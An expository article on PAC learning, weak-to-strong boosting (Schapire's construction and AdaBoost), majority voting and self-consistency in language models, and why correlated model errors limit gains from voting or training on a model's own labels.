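# What boosting and PAC learning say about amplifying weak judgments and training on one's own labels

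## The question and the learning theory it rests on

Boosting is a machine learning technique that combines many prediction rules, each only slightly better than a coin flip, into one that is almost always right. It came out of computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many examples and how much computation a program needs to predict well on cases it has not seen. Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions and is right 60% of the time. Several results in this theory bear on whether a procedure built from that judge alone can be right 99% of the time.

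Developers now train some language models on answers that the models themselves wrote or graded, hoping that the next model will be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Whether the theorems support that hope depends on what "judge" and "alone" mean in the question, and on where information about the right answers enters the process.

### Learning a threshold from examples

Suppose a workshop tests metal brackets of one make. Every bracket holds below the same critical load and breaks at or above it, but nobody knows what that load is. A learning program receives a set of loads, each labeled "held" or "broke", and must predict the outcome for new loads.

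The standard framework for such problems is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes it in terms that apply directly here. The loads come from a probability distribution D, under which some loads turn up often and others rarely. A true labelling function f, also known as the *concept*, labels each load x "held" if x is below the critical load a\* and "broke" otherwise. The program outputs a *hypothesis* h, a rule that predicts an outcome for any load. The *error* of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) when x is a fresh draw from D. If the program puts its cut at b, its error is the probability that a load drawn from D falls between b and a\*.

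The program has only a training sample of m loads, drawn independently from D, with their true outcomes. It has no direct access to D or f. An obvious way to use the sample is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM, which chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on it. For the brackets, any cut between the heaviest load that a bracket held and the lightest load that broke one makes no mistakes on the sample.

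ERM can fail badly if any rule is allowed. A rule that memorises the sample and answers "broke" everywhere else also makes no mistakes on the sample, and it can be wrong on half of all new cases. So the program has to search only a class H of candidate rules fixed in advance, here all single thresholds. The choice of class comes from prior knowledge about brackets, not from the sample.

Even with a good class, a finite sample leaves the cut slightly off, and an unlucky sample can leave it far off. PAC learning sets two tolerances, ε for the error of the final rule and δ for the chance of an unlucky sample. A class H is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm and a sample size m(ε, δ) that work for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every f in H. Given m(ε, δ) examples drawn from D and labeled by f, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with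 error at most ε.

For thresholds, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that ln(2/δ)/ε examples suffice. To be 95% sure of a rule that is 99% accurate, the workshop needs 369 tests. The cut can be off by more than ε only if no test fell in the strip of loads with probability ε just below a\*, or none fell in the matching strip just above it, so the tests near the critical load are the ones that determine the cut. For each strip, the chance of receiving no test is (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks exponentially as the number of tests m grows.

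Richer classes need more examples. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced the *VC dimension*, which measures how rich a class is. A class *shatters* a set of points if its rules can produce every pattern of yes and no on them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single load, since the cut can go on either side of it. They cannot shatter two, because no threshold makes the lighter load break and the heavier one hold, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, and upright rectangles in the plane have 4. The number of adjustable parameters is not a reliable substitute, because a family of sine-wave rules with one adjustable number has infinite VC dimension.

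Up to constant factors, PAC learning a class of VC dimension d requires at least (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, and (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for any ERM rule to succeed. If d is infinite, no algorithm can PAC learn the class, because for any sample size the class shatters some set twice as large, and the labels on the sampled half of that set are consistent with every labelling of the other half.

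All this assumes that some rule in H is perfect. If no rule is, the learner can only aim for an error rate within ε of that of the best rule in H. This is called *agnostic* PAC learning, and the number of examples needed rises to the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

### Weak and strong learners

A *strong learner* is an algorithm that meets the PAC definition, so given enough examples it reaches any accuracy short of perfection. A *weak learner* only has to return, with high probability, a rule whose error is at most 1/2 − γ, for some fixed γ above zero. As in the PAC definition, this must hold for every distribution D and every f in the class. The number γ is called the *edge*, so a rule that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.1.

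*Understanding Machine Learning* has an example that fits the workshop. Suppose a second make of bracket survives low and high vibration frequencies but breaks in a band between them, and the program can only use rules with a single cut, in either direction. No such rule describes the bracket correctly. But at least one of the three regions has probability at most 1/3, and some single-cut rule is right on the other two. The best single-cut rule therefore has error at most 1/3, whatever the distribution. ERM on a large enough sample comes within 1/12 of that, which gives an error of at most 5/12 and an edge of 1/12. This makes it a weak learner. More data will not make it a strong one, because every single-cut rule is wrong at least a third of the time when the three regions are equally likely.

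Weak learning was introduced to prove that some problems cannot be learned efficiently. Kearns and Valiant defined it in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989, journal version 1994). Under their definition, a weak learner's edge over random guessing may shrink as the problem grows, but no faster than one over a polynomial in the problem's size. They then showed that an efficient algorithm that learned Boolean formulae even this weakly could break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. In their argument, the learner is an eavesdropper who has the public key. She can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each one gives her a correctly labelled example of decryption. These examples contain enough information to identify a short rule for decrypting, but if RSA is secure, she cannot find that rule in a reasonable time.

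This left open the possibility that some classes could be learned at 51% accuracy but no better than, say, 70%. Kearns and Valiant asked in 1988 and 1989 whether such classes exist or whether weak and strong learnability are equivalent. In *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a project for a machine learning class, Kearns (1988) formally stated the question and called it the Hypothesis Boosting Problem: if an efficient algorithm can learn a class weakly, can some efficient algorithm learn it strongly?

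The word "efficient" is essential because, as Kearns pointed out, weak learning already takes essentially as many examples as strong learning, so the two are equivalent given unlimited computing time. An edge on every distribution guarantees a finite VC dimension, because a class of infinite VC dimension is not even weakly learnable. By the sample bound, ERM on enough labelled examples then reaches any accuracy, though there may be no fast way to find the best rule. So when boosting amplifies a weak learner, it adds no information about the truth that the labelled examples lacked.

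There were reasons to expect the answer to be no. Kearns had a counterexample to the most natural method, running the weak learner many times on the same distribution and taking a majority vote. Kearns and Valiant had also shown that when all inputs are equally likely, monotone Boolean functions (those whose answer never goes from yes to no when an input switches on) are weakly learnable but not strongly learnable. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, nevertheless proved that the answer is yes. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn a class to 99.9% accuracy, then on some distribution no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing. Yu and Zhou (2009), in *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability*, point out that a negative answer would have ruled out high accuracy for some problems, while the positive answer means designers don't have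 to build a highly accurate algorithm directly.

Converting a weak learner into a strong one requires true labels. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert, 2023) gives the smallest achievable number of examples as d/(γ²ε) + ln(1/δ)/ε, up to a constant factor, where d is now the VC dimension of the weak learner's own rules. Cutting the edge γ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first term a hundred times larger.

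### Three meanings of "weak judgment"

A judge who is right 60% of the time could be any of three kinds, and different theorems assume different kinds.

A weak judge could be a source of *noisy answers*. For example, an inspector might judge a bracket correctly with probability 0.6 each time he looks at it, independently of his earlier looks. Repetition helps here because correct verdicts tend to outnumber wrong ones over many looks. It would not help if every later look simply repeated the first verdict.

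It could be a *weak rule*, meaning a fixed rule that is right on 60% of the cases from one particular distribution. Such a rule makes the same errors every time it is asked. Suppose loads are spread evenly between 0 and 1 tonne and the rule puts the critical load at 0.5. If the true critical load is 0.1, the rule is wrong for loads between 0.1 and 0.5. If it is 0.9, the rule is wrong between 0.5 and 0.9. Its accuracy is 60% in both cases, so the rule alone can't show which one holds. The two cases require different answers on 80% of loads, and any answer on those loads is wrong in one case or the other. Any procedure built from the rule alone therefore has an error of at least 40% in one of the cases, and can't guarantee more than 60% accuracy. If these are the only two candidates, a single real test at 0.5 tonnes would show which is true and raise accuracy to 100%.

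Amplifying a weak edge can also be computationally infeasible, even when true labels are plentiful. Kearns constructed a class from the number-theory problem of recognising which numbers are squares modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers believe that without the primes no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing. He added two special points with known labels to this class and fixed the distribution so that they make up 1% of the cases. Answering those two correctly and flipping a coin on everything else gives 50.5% accuracy, with the edge over chance coming entirely from the two points. Under the cryptographic assumption, no efficient procedure can do appreciably better.

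Finally, the judge could meet the definition of a *weak learner*, an algorithm that takes labelled examples from any distribution and returns a rule with an edge on that distribution. Schapire's theorem assumes this, and it is a far stronger assumption than 60% accuracy. Removing the two special points from Kearns's class, or making them very rare, eliminates the edge, and a true weak learner would have to find a new one among the remaining cases. Kearns concluded that any proof of the equivalence must use the edge on every distribution.

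A language model that scores 60% on a yes/no test has done better than chance on one distribution of questions. Its answers may also vary from one sample to the next, so it is partly a source of noisy answers, but the score doesn't show that its errors are independent. It also doesn't show that training the model on the questions it got wrong would make it do better than chance on them. Anyone who wants to apply the boosting theorem to the model has to establish that separately.

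### What "alone" means

In PAC learning, the labels come from the target function f, so every example is labeled correctly. When a model trains on its own output, the labels no longer come from f. A *pseudo-label* is a label that a model produces and training treats as true. *Self-training* means training a model on its own pseudo-labels. An *external signal* is any information about the correct answers that enters training from outside the model. It can come from a person marking answers, or from a program that runs code against tests or checks a proof step by step. People also provide one when they throw out bad answers and keep the rest, because their choices carry information about which answers were good.

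A *closed loop* is training in which no external signal enters once the starting model and the unlabelled questions are in place. Its output therefore depends only on the starting model, the questions and random numbers. If the earlier rule with its cut at 0.5 labels a million new loads, ERM on those pseudo-labels will return a cut at 0.5, or extremely close to it. If the critical load is 0.9, the new rule is still right about 60% of the time, however many rounds follow.

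A pretrained language model starts with more information than that rule, because it has learned from an enormous body of human-written text that includes correct answers, worked solutions and corrections. "No external signal" can therefore only mean none after this starting point. The model may hold information that its first answer to a question does not use, as if the bracket program had stored a record of the test at 0.5 tonnes but did not use it when placing its cut. A closed loop that brought the record into use would raise accuracy without any new information. This may be difficult, since the eavesdropper also has all the information and cannot use it.

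Unlabelled questions can also help. If the loads fall into two clusters with a gap between them, and there is reason to think the critical load lies in the gap, then their positions alone considerably narrow down where to cut. In a closed loop, that reason has to be part of the starting model or of the training method somebody chose for it.

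## Voting among many weak judgments

The simplest way to amplify weak judgments is to collect many of them and go with the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this in 1785. His *jury theorem* assumes that a group votes on a yes/no question with a correct answer, and that each member is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above 1/2, a larger group is more likely to be right, and a large enough group is almost certain to be. If p is below 1/2, larger groups do worse, and a single voter does best.

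### Independent votes

The bracket inspector is right 60% of the time at each independent look. The majority of three looks is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 looks, he needs at least 51 correct verdicts for the majority to be right. He gets 60.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when his total falls about two standard deviations below average. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time.

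Hoeffding's inequality gives a general bound. A judge with edge γ is right with probability 1/2 + γ, so the majority can err only if the share of correct votes falls at least γ below its expected value. For n independent votes, the probability of that is at most exp(−2γ²n). The bound is loose. For the 101 looks, it gives a 13% chance of error, while the actual chance is about 2%. But it shows how the number of votes needed grows as the edge shrinks. By this bound, 346 votes are enough to guarantee 99.9% accuracy at an edge of 0.1, and about 34,500 are enough at an edge of 0.01.

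Counting votes creates no information. Each look is a fresh measurement of the bracket, and the majority pools what the measurements contain.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the answer with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for this case. If there are A possible answers and the probability of a model's most frequent answer exceeds the runner-up's by a margin m, then a vote among K independent samples returns the most frequent answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)exp(−Km²/2). With two answers, m equals 2γ and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's. Voting can therefore return the correct answer even when the model is right only 30% of the time, provided that each wrong answer is less common than the correct one. But the bound applies to the most frequent answer whether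 or not it is correct.

### Asking one judge again and again

A judge who is right 90% of the time on the easy 60% of questions and 15% of the time on the hard 40% also averages 60%. Repeated voting pushes accuracy towards 100% on the easy questions and towards zero on the hard ones, so overall accuracy converges to 60%.

| Votes per question | Judge who is right 60% of the time on every question | Judge who is right 90% of the time on easy questions, 15% on hard ones |
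|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60.8% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 60.6% |
| 101 | 98% | 60.0% |

Votes on a given question are still independent, but the errors cluster on the hard questions. If the judge's first vote on a randomly chosen question is wrong, the question is probably hard, and a second vote will be wrong 74% of the time instead of 40%. The slight rise and fall in the last column is typical of a mix of easy and hard questions. According to *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a mix can make voting accuracy change direction as votes are added.

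Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as the number of samples grows, voting accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the judge's most probable answer is right. By the law of large numbers, the observed frequencies of the answers approach their true probabilities, so the most probable answer eventually wins the vote on each question.

Average accuracy doesn't determine that share. A judge who is always right on a third of yes/no questions and right 40% of the time on the others also averages 60%, but voting over many of this judge's answers lowers accuracy to 33%. When there are more than two possible answers, even the judge's accuracy on a single question isn't enough to predict the vote. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of 20 stored answers to one question, eight of them correct. A vote among nine of these, drawn at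 random, is right 20.5% of the time if the twelve wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

### Where voting levels off in language models

Developers use the same idea with language models in a method called *self-consistency*. They have the model answer a question several times, with some randomness in how it writes each answer, and take the most frequent final answer. Early gains were large. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote among 40, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

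However, the gains from voting stop early. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) showed voting levelling off while pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, kept rising. Bay and Yearick measured the gap between voting and pass@k on logs that other researchers had released. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, with up to 10,000 samples per problem, a single try was right 77% of the time. Voting levelled off at 87%, although practically every problem had at least one correct sample.

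The gap was wider for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 500 competition mathematics problems. It scored about 27% with one sample. Voting raised the score to 45% after about 64 samples and barely changed it after that, while pass@256 was 88%. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. So in most of the problems that voting got right, the correct answer led with less than half the votes because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

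Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 open-weight models with up to 30 samples each, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Increasing the number of votes from two to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Pass@30, the share of questions that at least one of 30 samples answers correctly, was 4.8 to 20.1 points higher than the vote's accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič also predicted the voting results from how often each model gave each answer, treating repeated samples on a question as independent. The predictions were off by about half a point on average, which supports the explanation that voting stalls because the most frequent answer is often wrong.

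The prompts asked for the answer before any explanation, which probably limited what voting could do. The two models that reasoned first anyway gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 votes, while the others gained at most one point. At a higher sampling temperature, one model found the right answer at least once on more questions, but its voting accuracy stayed the same because the extra variety was in the wrong answers.

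Models trained specifically to reason have less to gain from voting. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), eight votes added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. However, the reasoning models started at around 95%, and the two gains are similar in proportion to the errors left to fix. Gui and colleagues tested four model configurations on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that left more room for improvement. The configurations scored between 39% and 66% with nine votes, and increasing the number of votes to 17 added between 0.19 and 0.56 points.

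Voting can also do harm. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, defines a *backfire* as a question on which a vote among 64 samples is expected to do worse than a single sample. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports a backfire rate of 56.6% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Bahuguna tried to identify the questions worth voting on from a few samples, but neither the samples' agreement nor the model's uncertainty about each word was a reliable guide. Rewarding a model in training for matching its own majority answer would reinforce the error on such questions.

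### Different models, same mistakes

A panel of different judges could avoid this problem if they erred on different questions. If three judges each get a third of the questions wrong, and no two err on the same one, their majority is always right, though each judge is right only 67% of the time. Voting can also make accuracy worse. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, and exactly two of them err on 60% of the questions while none errs on the rest, the majority is right only 40% of the time. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, a majority can do worse than its average member, but its error is never more than twice the average error. This bound holds because a majority errs only where at least half of the judges do.

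Some developers already rely on differences between models when training them. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, for example, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the combined answer of several models as a training signal. How much the combined answer can add depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used public data from two leaderboards, Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one from Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had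 ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. This makes voting less useful for a panel of the best available models. It also makes one model less reliable at grading another, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

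Some of this agreement may reflect errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. All 37 chose the same "wrong" option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The paper attributes this agreement to flaws in the test.

Faulty answer keys can't explain all shared errors, because models also share errors on tests where the panel's vote scores below one of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

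Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of nine models is worth. The models, from seven developers, judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the answer key. The average correlation φ between the errors of two judges was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics, n/(1 + (n − 1)φ), converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. For this panel it gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

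The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority was right on about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, so using models from several developers does not guarantee independence. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, their errors became more correlated.

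A simple model shows why adding judges doesn't eliminate the errors they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) assumes that each judge errs when a normally distributed score crosses a threshold, and that a fraction ρ of the score's variance is common to all judges. If each judge has accuracy α, the majority's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ) as the panel grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 60% accuracy per judge and a quarter of the variance shared, the majority's accuracy approaches only about 69%.

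Mixed panels have uses. Fortuna and Bertalanič selected the best five-model panel on half of their questions and tested it on the other half. It scored 83.2%, 22 points above its average member but below its strongest member, at 86.8%. On rough numerical estimates, such as those of physical or demographic quantities, a panel of five small models beat its best member because some models guessed too high where others guessed too low. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that consensus across models can outperform process reward models, which are trained to grade individual steps of reasoning. But its theory also includes a "shared-error floor", the probability that all models agree on the same wrong answer, an error that no measure of agreement can detect.

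### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If judges' errors are independent, how often they agree gives information about each judge's accuracy. Suppose three judges answer many yes/no questions and nobody knows the correct answers. Judge i is right with probability pᵢ, whether the true answer is yes or no. Define aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for a coin flip and −1 for a judge who is always wrong.

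Suppose judge i is right with probability pᵢ, and let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. Two independent judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + a₁a₂)/2. Doubling their agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives a₁a₂. That product isn't enough to determine both a₁ and a₂, but with three judges there are three products and three unknowns.

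With accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the values of a are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. An observer who sees only the votes finds that judges 1 and 2 agree on 62% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 56%, and judges 2 and 3 on 54%. The products are therefore 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other judges:

a₁² = (0.24 × 0.12)/0.08 = 0.36

Taking a₁ = 0.6 gives an accuracy of 0.8, and the same calculation recovers 0.7 and 0.6 for the others. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this *triplet method* to combine rough automatic labelling rules into training labels, and notes that an equivalent formula for crowdsourced workers dates from 2013.

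But a₁² = 0.36 also allows a₁ = −0.6. Judges with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, since reversing all three signs leaves every product unchanged. No amount of further voting can distinguish these two cases, so settling the choice takes information from outside the votes. *Embroid* (2023) resolves the ambiguity by assuming that every source beats random guessing. It would be enough to assume that most do, or to check one judge against questions with known answers.

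If the judges' accuracies are known, a weighted vote can be more accurate than a simple majority. For independent judges, the best rule gives each vote a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. In the example the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The first is larger than the other two combined, so the best rule always follows judge 1 and is right on 80% of questions, compared with 78.8% for a simple majority. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, also combines its rules by a weighted vote.

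Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, which handles questions with more than two possible answers and judges who make some kinds of error more than others. It starts from provisional answers, usually the majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each judge gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer to each question is correct, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change. Starting from the majority vote assumes that most judges are better than chance.

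Both methods also need the judges' errors to be independent given the true answer. Suppose someone samples the judge from the table three times per question and treats the samples as three judges. The samples often agree, on hard questions as well as easy ones, and each product is 0.58. The formula then estimates the judge's accuracy at 88%, when it is really 60%. Similarly, if two judges with 60% accuracy always give the same answer, and a third, independent judge has 80% accuracy, the formula estimates accuracy at 100% for the first two and 56% for the third.

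When Kohli's panel of nine models judged sentence pairs, the Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than the 72.0% from a simple majority vote. Across the four datasets, it closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Weighting the judges by their accuracy against the answer key, an external signal, reached only 72.2% on the same sentence pairs.

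## How boosting builds a strong learner from a weak one

A panel of judges gains little from voting when its members make the same mistakes. Boosting addresses this by training each new rule on examples chosen so that the previous rule would do no better than chance on them. Choosing those examples requires true labels to identify the earlier mistakes.

### Schapire's construction

Schapire's 1990 proof gives an explicit procedure. Suppose a weak learner returns rules with error at most a on any distribution, for some a below 1/2. The procedure calls it three times:

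1. Train a rule h₁ on examples from the original distribution D.
2. Train h₂ on a distribution D₂ on which h₁ is right exactly half the time. To draw an example from D₂, flip a coin. On heads, draw labelled examples from D until h₁ gets one right. On tails, draw until h₁ gets one wrong.
3. Train h₃ only on examples where h₁ and h₂ disagree.

The combined rule is the majority vote of the three. When h₁ and h₂ agree, their answer stands, and otherwise h₃ decides.

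With 1,000 brackets and a = 0.4, h₁ is wrong on 400. D₂ gives those 400 the same total weight as the other 600. If h₂ errs on 40% of each group, h₁ and h₂ are both wrong on 160 brackets and disagree on 480. Then h₃ errs on 40% of the 480, which is 192, so the vote makes 160 + 192 = 352 mistakes. If h₂'s mistakes instead all fall among the 400 brackets that h₁ got wrong, both rules are wrong on 320 and disagree on 80. Then h₃ errs on 32 of those 80, and the total is again 352.

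It doesn't matter how h₂ distributes its mistakes. Let u be the share of D₂ on which both rules are wrong, and v the share on which only h₂ is wrong, so that u + v = a. Going back from D₂ to D shrinks the region where h₁ is wrong from 1/2 to a, and stretches the rest from 1/2 to 1 − a. Under D, then, both rules are wrong with probability 2au, and they disagree with probability (a − 2au) + 2(1 − a)v. The error of the vote is

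2au + a[(a − 2au) + 2(1 − a)v] = a² + 2a(1 − a)(u + v) = 3a² − 2a³

If some of the three rules have an error below a, the result is at least as good.

If three independent voters each err with probability a, as in the inspector's three looks at a bracket, their majority vote has the same error as that of Schapire's three rules. Schapire's rules don't have to be independent, because filtering the examples reduces the error as much as independence would, though the filtering requires true labels.

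One application of the procedure reduces an error of 0.40 only to 0.352. To reduce it further, the procedure calls itself in place of the weak learner, so each of its three rules is itself a majority vote of three rules. Each added level of recursion triples the number of weak rules.

| Levels of the construction | Error at most | Weak rules used, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 3 |
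| 2 | 0.284 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 243 |
| 6 | 0.0024 | 729 |

The error falls slowly at first, because near 50% each level multiplies the edge by only about 1.5. A weak learner with an edge of 0.01 therefore needs about six more levels than one with an edge of 0.1, and about 700 times as many rules. Once the error is small, each level reduces it to about three times its square. A seventh level would reduce the error in the table to less than 0.00002.

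Filtering also uses up examples. If h₁ is wrong on one case in a hundred, the procedure has to draw about a hundred labelled examples to find one mistake. Schapire limits how many examples this takes by estimating the errors of h₁ and h₂ first and stopping if either rule is already good enough. He also gives a faster version that makes h₁ answer wrongly some of the time during training, so that its mistakes are easier to find. This requires knowing the right answers, which are available because every training example comes with its true label.

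### AdaBoost step by step

Yoav Freund soon showed that a single majority vote could replace Schapire's nested majorities, but his algorithm had to know the edge γ in advance. Freund and Schapire removed that requirement in AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", which they published in its full form in 1997. It works on a fixed set of N labelled examples and gives each one a weight instead of filtering a stream. All weights start at 1/N. In each round t, AdaBoost does the following:

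1. Train the weak learner on the weighted examples to get a rule hₜ.
2. Compute the weighted error eₜ, the total weight of the examples on which hₜ differs from the true label.
3. Give hₜ a vote of ln((1 − eₜ)/eₜ).
4. Multiply the weight of every example that hₜ got right by eₜ/(1 − eₜ), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.

After T rounds, the final rule is the weighted vote of h₁ to h_T. Each rule's voting weight, set in step 3, has the same form as the best weight for an independent judge, ln(p/(1 − p)), except that p is the rule's accuracy on the reweighted examples.

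For example, suppose the workshop has tested ten brackets of the make that breaks only in a band of vibration frequencies. Three tested below the band held, four tested in the band broke, and three tested above it held. The weak learner can use only rules with a single cut, including rules that give the same answer at every frequency.

In the first round, the weak learner can do no better than a rule that misclassifies three brackets. Say it picks the rule that predicts "broke" up to the top of the band and "held" above it, which is wrong on the three low-frequency brackets. The rule's error is 0.3, and its vote is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the seven correctly classified brackets by 0.3/0.7, which lowers their total from 0.7 to 0.3, the same as the total for the three misclassified brackets. After rescaling, the two groups each carry half the weight, and the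 weight of each misclassified bracket has risen from 0.100 to 0.167.

On these new weights, the first rule has an error of exactly 1/2. The same is true of the rule from every round, whatever its original error, because step 4 shrinks the total weight of the correctly classified examples to match the total weight of the mistakes. A weak learner that returned the same rule again would have no edge, so it has to find a different one.

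| Round | Weight of each low-frequency bracket | Weight of each bracket in the band | Weight of each high-frequency bracket | The rule is wrong on | Weighted error | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | the three low | 0.300 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.071 | 0.071 | the three high | 0.214 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.045 | 0.167 | the four in the band | 0.182 | 1.50 |

The second rule predicts "held" below the band and "broke" within and above it. The third predicts "held" everywhere. On each bracket, two rules are right and one is wrong. Any two votes outweigh the third, so the weighted vote is right on all ten brackets. It predicts "broke" only inside the band, which no single-cut rule can do.

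### The bound on training error

We can see why this works in general by leaving out the rescaling and tracking the total weight, which starts at 1. In round t, the mistakes keep their weight, which is a fraction eₜ of the current total, and the weight of the rest falls from a fraction 1 − eₜ of that total to eₜ. This multiplies the total by 2eₜ, so after T rounds it equals the product of all the factors 2eₜ.

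Now take an example that the final vote gets wrong. The rules that were right about it hold at most half of the total vote. Each of those rules multiplied the example's weight by eₜ/(1 − eₜ), which is the exponential of minus its vote. The example's final weight is therefore at least 1/N times the product, over all rounds, of √(eₜ/(1 − eₜ)). The examples that the vote gets wrong can't weigh more than all the examples together, so the share of training examples that it gets wrong is at most the product of

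2eₜ/√(eₜ/(1 − eₜ)) = 2√(eₜ(1 − eₜ))

Writing eₜ as 1/2 − γₜ turns each factor into √(1 − 4γₜ²), which is at most exp(−2γₜ²). If the edge γₜ is at least γ in every round, the training error after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T).

With 1,000 training examples, an error below 1/1,000 means no mistakes. For γ = 0.1, that takes ln(1,000)/0.02 rounds, or 346. Hoeffding's inequality gave the same number of independent votes for 99.9% accuracy because the two formulas are identical. So on the training set, boosting matches the guarantee for independent votes without assuming independence.

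The bound can be loose. After the three rounds on the ten brackets, it allows a training error of up to 58%, while the actual error is zero. But it uses the edge measured in each round, so rounds with larger edges lower the bound more, and nobody has to know the smallest edge beforehand.

AdaBoost uses the true labels to train each rule, and then compares the rule's predictions with those labels to compute its weighted error and the new weights. Over 346 rounds, it compares 346,000 predictions with the same 1,000 labels. It needs no additional labels, but it can't update the weights without these. If the first rule's own predictions replaced the true labels, its measured error would be zero and AdaBoost would have no mistakes to correct.

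### From the training set to new cases

A rule that is right on every training example may simply have memorised them. One reason to expect more from a boosted rule is that the number of rounds grows slowly. At an edge of 0.1, a thousand examples take 346 rounds and a million take 691. A vote among T rules from a class of VC dimension d has a VC dimension of at most about Td log T. As the number of examples m grows, the richness of the final rule therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of m, while the evidence grows with m itself. Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, sketch how an argument of this kind bounds the error on new cases. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

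d ln(m/d) ln(m)/(γ²m) + ln(1/δ)/m

By this argument, boosting should stop as soon as the training error reaches zero, because each further round makes the combined vote more complex. But Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1997) reported in *Boosting the margin* that in experiments the test error usually doesn't increase, even when the boosted rule becomes very large.

They explained this by the *margin*, which measures how decisively a vote is right: the share of the vote for the correct answer minus the share against it. It runs from −1 to 1. In the example with ten brackets, the votes add up to 3.65, and the margin is 0.54 for the low-frequency brackets, 0.29 for the high-frequency ones and 0.18 for those in the band. More rounds can raise the smallest margins even after the vote makes no mistakes on the training data.

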